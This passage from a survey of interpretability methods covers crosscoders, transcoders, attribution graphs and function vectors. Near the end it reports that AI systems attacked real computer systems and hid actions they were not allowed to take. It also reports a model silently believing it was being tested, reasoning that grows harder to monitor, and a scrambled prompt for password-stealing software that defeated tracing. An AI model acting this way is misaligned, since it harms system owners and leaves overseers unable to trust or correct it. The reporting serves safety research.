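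Lawson and colleagues measured the variance of the layer at which a feature fires, giving more weight to layers where it fires more strongly. Suppose a feature fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, equally strongly. The variance is zero for each token alone and 9 for the two together. In models including Pythia, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, a feature's variance on one token was only about 1–10% of its variance over all tokens. The variance over all tokens was large, at 54–88% of the total variance for all features combined.

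If a feature becomes active at an earlier layer in one text than in another, the model may have computed the concept sooner. The difference can also come from how a multi-layer SAE works. Each of its features has the same direction at every layer, so if a concept's direction shifts between layers, the SAE will represent it with one feature after another, even if the model represents the concept throughout. The SAE also keeps only the 32 strongest features at each layer, so a feature can drop out because others have become stronger.

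Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for shifting directions with a tuned lens, a learned transformation that converts each layer's activations into the form used at the last layer. Features then stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern was similar. The researchers concluded that this drift is a serious obstacle to finding meaningful variables with SAEs. But the correction was fairly crude, because the lens applies one transformation to a whole layer and different concepts may drift in different ways.

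### Crosscoders

A crosscoder lets each feature have a different direction at every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. If a₁ to aₙ are the activations at n layers for one token, the encoder combines them into a single list of strengths:

f = ReLU(W₁a₁ + W₂a₂ + … + Wₙaₙ + c)

Each layer then has its own decoder, which reconstructs that layer's activation from the shared list:

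âₗ = Dₗf + bₗ

Training minimises the total reconstruction error across all layers plus a penalty on the feature strengths. A feature therefore counts as the same at two layers if a single strength can be used to reconstruct both, even if its direction differs between them.

Crosscoders are meant to remove duplicate features. Suppose "blue" and "square" are present at five consecutive layers, and the model combines them into "blue square", which is present at the last three. Separate SAEs would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features to describe this, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. Most of the links between the 13 features would only connect a concept to its own copy at another layer.

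In tests on an 18-layer model, a crosscoder did much better than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, which shows that the layers share a lot of structure. But it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded before and after it, often gradually. Their directions changed substantially between layers, even where the features remained strong, but much less than chance would predict. These changes support the view that a multi-layer SAE can stop detecting a concept that is still present.

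Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder around a single MLP, to separate the features the MLP creates from those it passes on. One new feature fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs, judged by the weights, were features for individual words of this kind. The weights are better evidence for an OR-like combination than firing statistics, because they show a possible route from the inputs to the new feature.

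The usual measure of a feature's spread over layers can be misleading. It uses the length of the feature's direction at each layer, which reflects how much the feature contributes to the crosscoder's output there. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much each feature depends on the crosscoder's input from each layer. They trained crosscoders on eight layers of four models, set one layer's input to zero at a time, and recorded how much each feature's strength changed. On a scale from 1, where a feature depends on only one layer, to 8, where it depends equally on all of them, the average was about 2, while the lengths had suggested a value above 7.

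The concepts may still be present at more than two layers. If the same information is available at all eight, the encoder can read it from only one. A long direction at a layer also does not show that the layer helped to build the concept.

Demou and colleagues also designed a version that hides random layers from the encoder during training, which penalises features that depend on only one layer. It also makes the features share a limited set of patterns across layers. The new features depended on about twice as many layers, reconstructed the activations better, and more often had a coherent meaning. They depended on more layers partly because the training rewards this.

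### Concepts that form gradually

All of these methods treat a concept as either present or absent at each layer. A model might instead build a concept gradually over many layers. For example, each of ten layers could slightly correct an estimate of a town's latitude, which might be accurate only after the tenth. Training would not discourage this, because the training loss depends only on the model's final predictions. Spreading the work across layers could also let the model build many concepts in parallel.

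If each layer adds a little more of the same direction, the intermediate stages are weaker versions of the finished concept, and an ordinary SAE could describe them. A stage that is useful only as input to the next one is harder to describe. For example, after five layers, the activation might contain a quantity that roughly tracks latitude but is wrong for islands and for towns named after other towns. People would have no word for this quantity, but an SAE at that layer would still have to reconstruct it, using up features that nobody could label well.

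The gradual rise and fall of crosscoder features is consistent with this idea, but Lindsey and colleagues pointed out that we would also see it if one layer produced a complete feature and the next amplified it. Demou and colleagues' findings weaken the evidence further, since the lengths of the directions do not show which layers matter. But amplification can't explain why so few features in GPT-2 were passed on, because making a feature uniformly stronger leaves its correlation with the earlier feature unchanged. The model or the SAEs must have changed which inputs those features fired on.

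Gradual formation is therefore plausible but unproven. To test it, researchers would need to find out what each layer contributes to a concept and whether later layers use the unfinished versions. If concepts do form gradually, an accurate description of every step between neighbouring layers might still make little sense. Methods that let one feature contribute to several layers' outputs, such as cross-layer transcoders, would then have an advantage.

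### Training features to predict the next layer

Instead of matching features after training, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained them to correspond. In their method, S2S, the features at each layer predict the activation at the next layer rather than rebuilding their own. Training has two phases. In the first, 64 features are active at once, and the loss compares the predicted next activation ĥ with the real one, h:

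‖ĥ − h‖²

The second phase allows only 32 active features and works backwards from the last layer. The last layer's features learn to preserve the model's output. Each earlier layer then learns to make a prediction that activates the same features at the next layer as the real activation does:

‖E(ĥ) − E(h)‖²

Here E is the next layer's encoder, which training has already finished and now holds fixed.

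Kaneko and colleagues tested S2S on eight models, from GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters to Gemma 2 2B, and compared it with seven other methods trained on the same billion tokens. The table shows some results for GPT-2 Large. The second column, calculated from the weights, is the share of the total strength of a feature's links to the next layer that belongs to its five strongest links. Predictability is how much of the variation in the next layer's encoder readings a linear map can predict from this layer's readings. The next layer's readings are taken before the weaker ones are set to zero. Output change measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move when a prediction or reconstruction replaces the real activation. The ablation effect is the further change after removing the most active features.

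| Method | Share in top five links | Predictability | Output change | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.081 | 0.112 |
| Crosscoder | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.049 | 0.191 |
| S2S | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.046 | 0.229 |

The end-to-end SAE, which is also trained to preserve the model's output, comes closest to S2S on the last two measures. S2S had the most concentrated links and the highest predictability in all eight models. Its average ablation effect was 0.216, compared with 0.185 for the end-to-end SAE, which had a larger effect only on Pythia-160M. In steering tests on sentiment and truthfulness, S2S performed best in 15 of 16 cases.

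The researchers also used the links to follow features over several layers. In GPT-2 Large, a feature for praise such as "excellent performance" kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, while a feature for speech split into one for what someone said and another for who said it. A language model classified 72% of a sample of S2S features as expressing the same concept as their strongest successor, compared with 48% for the end-to-end SAE and 2% for random pairs.

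Kaneko and colleagues ran several controls that help show how much of this correspondence was already in the model. Using the current activation unchanged as the prediction for the next layer gave a predictability of 0.32, averaged over the eight models, compared with 0.59 for S2S. Some of the correspondence therefore arises simply because the residual stream changes slowly. A freely learned map from one layer's features to the next had far more concentrated links than S2S, with 0.77 in the top five against 0.54, but its predictability was only 0.31. Concentrated links are therefore easy to produce and don't by themselves show that the correspondence was already in the model.

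The most revealing control started from the same first phase on GPT-2 Large and received the same amount of further training, but was still trained to predict the whole activation. Its share in the top five links was 0.31, compared with 0.55 for S2S, and its predictability was 0.37, compared with 0.60. The two versions predicted the next activation almost equally well, leaving 13.7% and 14.2% of its variance unexplained. So two dictionaries can describe the same model about equally well but differ greatly in how neatly their layers correspond. S2S may have captured links that the control did not, or it may have learned features that make the model look more orderly than it is.

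Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of correspondence overlap with their training objective, and they treat steering and ablation as the main independent evidence. Ablating the most active S2S features affected the output more than ablating other active features of similar strength, which makes the result useful. But the experiment measures how a layer's features affect the output, not whether removing a particular feature also removes its supposed successor.

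### Correspondence and cause

Even a perfect match between two features would not show that one produced the other. Suppose a layer-1 feature and a layer-2 feature both fire on "Estonia". Layer 2 might compute its feature directly from the word's starting vector, which is still in the residual stream, without using the layer-1 feature. The two would fire together every time, but removing the layer-1 feature would leave the layer-2 feature unchanged.

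Balcells and colleagues tested whether earlier features help cause later ones by ablating the earlier feature in a sample of pairs. The effect on the later feature tended to be larger when the two were more similar, but the relationship was weak. The test could also miss real causes, because if either of two earlier features is enough to activate a later one, removing just one has no effect.

Similar directions are an even less complete guide to how features in different layers are related. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied how an MLP changes the residual stream between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. They looked for sets of three features: one already in the stream, one in the MLP's update, and one in the stream afterwards. They then removed the update feature and counted the effect as strong if the final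 feature changed by at least two standard deviations.

Of 262,735 candidate sets, 38,125 showed a strong effect. In 88% of these, neither of the first two features had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the final one, so a search for similar directions would have missed them. When the update feature and the final feature were that similar, though, 70% of the sets showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% overall. Searching by similarity mainly finds cases where the MLP writes a feature directly, and misses those where an update has an effect only in combination with features already present.

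The result was weaker in a larger model, Gemma 3 4B, where 54% of the strong effects fell below the threshold. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates in that model. The main test also removed only the update feature, so it doesn't show that the feature already in the stream was needed. In a smaller experiment on Pythia, removing features from the stream before the MLP strongly changed the matching update feature in 92% of the top-ranked pairs.

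## Tracing how later features are computed from earlier ones

Ablation can show that one feature helps to cause another, but it is too slow for mapping a whole computation. If 50 features are active per layer and token, a ten-token prompt in a twelve-layer model has 6,000 active features, and ablating each one requires another run of the model. In 2024, Sam Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, which avoid most of these runs by estimating the effect of each ablation. Later methods change the features so that researchers can calculate the links between them directly.

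### Estimating effects from slopes

A sparse feature circuit explains one measurable behaviour. For "the keys to the cabinet", the measure could be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives a slope for every feature, which is how fast the measure changes as the feature's strength changes. The estimated effect of changing the strength from f to f′ is then

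effect ≈ slope × (f′ − f)

If a feature for plural nouns has a strength of 3 and a slope of 0.5, removing it should lower the measure by about 1.5. To estimate how one feature affects another, researchers use the later feature's strength as the measure. Marks and colleagues kept only the features and links with large estimated effects. They also added a separate node to the circuit for the part of each activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, which makes it possible to see how much of the computation bypasses the features.

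The estimate is exact only when the effect follows a straight line. Suppose the measure rises one for one with a feature's strength up to 1 and then levels off. If the feature's strength is 3, the slope there is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although removing the feature would lower the measure by 1. Marks and colleagues also used a slower version that averages the slope over several strengths between the two values. From 0 to 3, the slope is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is ⅓, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct effect of 1.

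A circuit can be useful even if it is incomplete. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which profession and gender were correlated. When they identified the gender-related features in its circuit and removed them, the classifier relied much less on gender.

### Transcoders

Slopes describe one prompt and may change on the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained in 2024 why this is a particular problem for MLPs. An SAE feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A link between features on either side of an MLP passes through all of these neurons, and some switch on or off when the prompt changes. Researchers can either include every neuron, which makes the circuit unmanageably large, or measure the link on one prompt, which doesn't separate the model's behavior on that prompt from its general behavior.

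Their solution was the transcoder, a wide, sparse network that takes the place of an MLP. It has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output. Now take feature i in one transcoder and feature j in a later one. Let dᵢ be the direction that feature i adds to the output, and wⱼ the row of encoder weights that computes feature j. If we ignore the rescaling step between layers, feature i adds this amount to the input of feature j at the same token:

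fᵢ × (dᵢ · wⱼ)

If the dot product is 0.6, feature i contributes 1.2 when its strength fᵢ is 2, and 0.3 when its strength is 0.5. Only the strength depends on the prompt, so researchers can calculate the dot product for any two features without running the model on any text. But the weights belong to the transcoder, so they describe the model's own computation only as far as the transcoder imitates it correctly.

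SAEs and transcoders differ in emphasis. Both begin by encoding an activation as a list of features, and the two lists usually overlap a lot, so Grindrod warns against saying that SAEs capture what a model represents and transcoders capture what it computes. If an MLP mainly deals with word endings, a transcoder for it will tend to learn features for word endings, while an SAE has to cover everything in the activation.

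### Cross-layer transcoders

Training a separate transcoder for each layer still produces duplicate features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an analogy that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's partner. Part of the explanation was a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, each amplifying the next. If the transcoder for any one of those layers had lacked such a feature, the path would have been broken.

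In the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues used at Anthropic, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l and ŷₗ is the reconstruction of the MLP output there, the equations are

fₗ = JumpReLU(Wₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ f₁ + D₂→ₗ f₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ fₗ

D₂→ₗ holds the directions that layer-2 features add to the MLP output at layer l, and the same notation applies to the other layers. In the Copenhagen example, layer-1 features carried out the whole chain's computation.

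Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all layers and a penalty for each feature:

λ tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × fᵢ)

Here dᵢ contains all of the feature's output directions, and c is a constant. The function tanh grows steadily at first and then levels off at 1, so a clearly active feature adds about the same amount to the penalty however strong it is. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active features than the L1 penalty is. Multiplying by the length of dᵢ serves the same purpose as fixing every direction at length 1 in an SAE.

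Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

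### The replacement model

If we replace every MLP in the model with its reconstruction and leave attention unchanged, we get a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often its most likely next token matched the original's. To leave out easy predictions, they used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. The best replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original on 50% of these prompts, so on the other half we would be explaining a different answer from the original's. Even so, 50% is impressive, since an error at an early layer affects everything after it.

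To study one prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model, which corrects these errors. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction, and add this difference back as a constant, called an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which are the weights that determine how much information each token takes from the others, and the factors in the rescaling step. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

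The match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a curve near a point. For example, x² and 2x − 1 both equal 1 when x is 1. When x is 1.1 they are still close, at 1.21 and 1.20, but when x is 3 they are 9 and 5. Similarly, a local replacement model could respond quite differently from the original once someone changes a feature.

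### Attribution graphs

The freezing makes the links between features simple to calculate. With fixed patterns, attention only moves and mixes vectors in fixed proportions. The features replace the MLPs, so the only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold. The input to a feature is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens' starting vectors and error terms. Each contribution is the source's strength multiplied by a weight, as in an ordinary transcoder, but the weight covers every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

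Here is an example with invented numbers, for a feature that promotes the word "Austin" and has a threshold of 1.5:

| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Dallas" feature | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Error terms | | | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 2.3 |

The feature fires because the total, 2.3, is above the threshold. Without the "Texas" feature, the total would be 1.1 and it would not fire. Removing the "Dallas" feature would directly lower the total by only 0.2, but it might also weaken the "Texas" feature and so have a much larger indirect effect.

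An attribution graph is a diagram of all these contributions on one prompt, ending at the logits. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They convert the contributions to each node into positive shares that add up to 1, and multiply the shares along a path to get the path's strength. If "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to "say Austin", which supplies half of the input to the logit, that path has a strength of 0.2. Adding up all paths of every length gives each node's total influence on the output. If A is the table of shares, this sum is

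A + A² + A³ + …

The algorithm keeps the nodes and links with the most influence. Ameisen and colleagues measure what remains with a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the graph still accounts for. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the trade-off looked like this:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
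| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Finally, researchers manually group features with similar roles into supernodes. For example, on a prompt containing "Digital", three features responded to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped the three features into one supernode.

### From Dallas to Austin

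*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, to which Haiku answers "Austin". Haiku could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or memorised an association between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

The attribution graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut. On the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that promote naming a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both contributed to features that promote "Austin". The shortcut did not depend on the intermediate step.

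Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model by suppressing groups of features, setting each to a negative multiple of its usual strength. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

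In the most convincing test, the researchers ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that later layers use the state as an intermediate step. Swapping in features for places that are not US states sometimes required stronger activation, which suggests that these places fit the mechanism less well.

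Some of the other measurements are weaker evidence than they look. The editing method holds activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so any effect on features before that layer has to agree with the graph's direct links. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answer as the most important check, because these artefacts do not affect those changes. They also chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

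The swap shows composition across layers, but it doesn't show that Haiku has a general rule for finding capitals. The same later steps handled both Texas and California, as a rule would require, but a memorised list of fifty links, one from each state to its capital, would give the same result.

Features can also affect words much later in the text. In one experiment, Haiku ended the second line of a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before it. Suppressing them and activating a feature for "green" changed which final word was likely, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked features for the planned words.

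The researchers selected these examples from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Errors that build up

The information that SAEs fail to capture is a bigger problem for studying circuits than for studying a single dictionary. Inserting one SAE already makes a model's predictions worse, and Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that studying circuits requires inserting several at once, which could make the predictions even worse.

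Error terms correct the output, but they also contribute to later features. The graph doesn't show how an error term was computed, so tracing stops there. On one prompt, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens through features of a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37% when each layer had a separate transcoder. Larger dictionaries help, but Ameisen and colleagues found diminishing returns.

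The errors can also be concentrated in the part of the graph that matters most. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not tell from the graph what had activated the refusal features. This is worrying for safety work because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

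### Attention taken as given

Attribution graphs show the information that attention moves from one token to another, but not why attention moved it. Sometimes this leaves out the whole mechanism. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and its graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to that output. This explanation is correct but useless, because it doesn't show how attention found "Sally". Attention probably found it because the word came after "Aunt" the first time.

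This is the rule "repeat what followed this word last time". The graph includes the name the rule was applied to but not the rule itself, because the matching happens in the queries and keys, which the method freezes. A graph for a different name would also omit the rule.

Ameisen and colleagues had a similar problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph attributed the answer "B" to features for text that follows "(B)", but didn't show how Haiku identified this option as correct. They then found three features that fired on correct options, and interventions showed that these were important, but they could still only guess at much of the mechanism.

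Attention patterns are harder to break down and need separate methods, because each attention score multiplies a query by a key. The score therefore splits into contributions from pairs of features, one from each token. If two tokens each have 100 active features, there are 10,000 pairs for every head, and several heads may contribute to the same behavior.

### Many small parts, one prompt at a time

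The simple diagram for Dallas is a handmade summary. Pruned graphs often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, and many of the contributions are small. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed, so the grouping depends partly on judgment and may lose distinctions that matter in the model's computation.

It is also hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature that promotes "during" fired on only some of the prompts, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. Two graphs might therefore share no features even if the model did the same thing both times. This is a serious obstacle to finding rules, because a rule has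 to work across many prompts.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity is the reason for the output. Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know what switched off the "can't answer" features, but the graph doesn't include them. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing questions about Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This works when someone already suspects what to compare, but it isn't a general way to find the relevant features among tens of millions of inactive ones, so conditions that depend on a feature being inactive remain hard to discover.

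### Links that make no difference

Transcoders should avoid the limits of single prompts, since the weights between features are the same for every text. For a cross-layer transcoder, the weight from feature i to feature j at the same token, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of wⱼ with the sum of the directions that feature i adds before feature j's layer.

Most virtual weights were hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so their directions overlap, and almost every pair has some weight between them. If two features never fire on the same text, the weight between them has no effect, however large it is. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

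They obtained more sensible lists by taking into account how often the features fire together:

adjusted weight = virtual weight × average of (fᵢ × fⱼ) / average of fⱼ

Suppose feature j has a strength of 1 on 100 tokens, and feature i has a strength of 2 on 50 of those. The average of fᵢ × fⱼ then equals the average of fⱼ, so the adjusted weight equals the virtual weight. If feature i is never active with feature j, the adjusted weight is zero.

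The correction has its own drawbacks. Some extremely small virtual weights became important after the adjustment, so the result depends heavily on which features occur together and not just on how the model connects them. The correction also hides suppression. If feature i always prevents feature j from firing, the two never occur together, so the adjusted weight is zero despite the suppression. Considering only features that fire on a narrow task, such as addition, made the weights much clearer.

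### Getting the same answer by a different route

A replacement model could reproduce every MLP output on ordinary text and still compute it differently. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and the replacement model got the sizes of the effects wrong more than their directions. Larger dictionaries did not solve this and made the errors in size worse.

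The graphs were more accurate for individual links. Across pairs of features, the calculated influence of the earlier feature on the later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. Attribution graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about which features affect which others, but less reliable for predicting the size of an effect many layers later.

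*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) used a small model whose logical steps were known to show that a cross-layer transcoder can misrepresent a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps. The sparsity penalty can encourage this.

Suppose one layer of a model turns "Copenhagen" into "Denmark", and a later layer turns "Denmark" into "Scandinavia". An accurate description would use two active features, one for each step. But a cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature that detects "Copenhagen" and adds both "Denmark" at the first layer and "Scandinavia" at the second. Both outputs are right and only one feature is active, so the sparsity penalty is lower. If we added the "Denmark" direction to the model's activations on a text that doesn't mention Copenhagen, the model would go on to produce "Scandinavia", but the transcoder would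 not.

Cross-layer transcoders are convenient because they shorten chains of features, but this can also introduce errors. Shortening the chain of Copenhagen features made the graph easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues noticed that it also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. If the original model has such a loop, the shorter explanation of how it works is wrong.

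This bias tends to remove intermediate steps, so it can't easily explain the step through Texas in the Dallas example, and the swap with California confirmed that step in the original model. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is less certain, because a cross-layer transcoder might create that kind of link. In general, the lack of an intermediate step in such a graph is weak evidence that the model doesn't use one.

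### New tools and new priorities

Researchers outside Anthropic can now check some of these results. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, several groups have rebuilt the method. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows program released a library called Circuit Tracer, first for two small models from the Gemma and Llama families and later for Qwen3-4B. The library initially used a separate transcoder for each layer. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* reports that a later version also supports cross-layer transcoders, and that trained ones are available for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma.

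Researchers can use both kinds to explain the same behaviour and compare the results. The 2026 paper on unfaithful circuits did this and found preliminary evidence that the explanations sometimes differ sharply in language models too. When they differ, at least one needs further testing, though they could also agree and both be wrong in the same way.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying for complete explanations. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that they should, because understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really happening. It cites progress towards simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits, including work on circuit sparsity. Google DeepMind's team had already moved towards practical tasks in 2025, as Nanda described.

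Anthropic's team, which developed attribution graphs, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. The team's main goal used to be to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

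One reason is that complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have proved difficult. A second is that developers can often notice when something is wrong by reading a model's written reasoning, but models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A third is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and they can't wait for a complete account.

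Translating activations into ordinary language has been easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, this method helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Such a description can convey what an activation contains without showing which earlier features produced it. Lindsey argues that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly.

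## Removing features: facts and operations

The attribution graph for "Aunt Sally" contained the name the model repeated but not the rule for finding it. If some feature supports that rule, it should be active whatever name the text contains, and removing it should make the model worse at repeating every name. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for such features. They call a feature value-like if it is associated with fixed information, such as a fact about Paris, and pointer-like if it is associated with an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word. The terms come from programming, where a pointer holds the location of a value instead of the value itself.

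The idea that a model might represent an operation separately from its content is older, and the first good evidence for it came from work that did not use SAEs.

### Function vectors

A language model can work out a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. After "tall → short, wet → dry, early →", a capable model predicts "late". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single vector can replace the examples.

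They first tried a crude version, averaging the activations of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, at the last token of many antonym prompts. They then added this average at layer 12 while the model processed a new word with no examples, and the model gave the word's opposite 24% of the time.

To get a stronger vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated anything, and replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The head's score is the change in the probability of the right answer:

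score = P(right answer with the head's output replaced) − P(right answer without the replacement)

The function vector for a task is the sum of ten heads' average outputs on that task. These are the ten heads in GPT-J with the highest average score over all tasks. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals of countries and French translation.

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
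|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly when given ten good examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a sentence about what a word means, it gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55% of the time with it.

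The vector had much less effect when the researchers added it in late layers. This suggests that it triggers a computation in later layers, because a vector that contained the answer should work late as well. The vector also does more than promote a list of likely answers. The vector for capitals does favour words such as "Moscow" and "Paris" when converted directly into logits. But a substitute that Todd and colleagues built to match the antonym vector on its 100 most favoured tokens produced antonyms only 5% of the time, compared with 48% for the original. A substitute that matched it on all 50,000 tokens reached 40%, but this result is less informative because matching that many logits leaves little freedom in the vector.

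Some function vectors can be combined. The researchers took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added the vector for copying the last item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples in the prompt. The same method failed for translating the last word into French, where the combined vector reached 6% accuracy and examples in the prompt reached 45%.

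Later work supports the view that a function vector selects an ability already present in the model's weights. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 12 tasks on six models and found that function vectors worked best on tasks the models could already do fairly well without examples. One would expect this division between vector and weights if a model represents which operation the prompt requires but carries out the operation without representing it.

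### Features that detect and execute a task

A function vector is an average over many prompts and may mix several features. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, broke similar vectors into SAE features, mainly in Google's Gemma 1 2B. Running the SAE on a vector gave more than ten features, most of them irrelevant, partly because SAEs aren't trained on such averages. So the researchers started from the SAE's output and adjusted the feature strengths to make the model do the task well, while penalizing their total. Across several models, this cut the number of active features by 50–80% and kept the vector's effect.

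The remaining features included some that the researchers called executors. In ordinary text, the antonym executor fires on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. In prompts that give examples with arrows, about 90% of the executors' total activation fell on the arrows, where the model has to produce an answer. Strengthening one executor usually improved only one task, although translation tasks shared some features.

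The researchers then adapted Marks and colleagues' sparse feature circuits to find what activates the executors. They found detectors, which fire when a task has just been completed. About 97% of the detectors' activation fell on the answers in the examples. When the researchers removed a detector's direction and held the attention patterns fixed, the matching executor usually became much weaker. The link was weak for naming a person's profession and for turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

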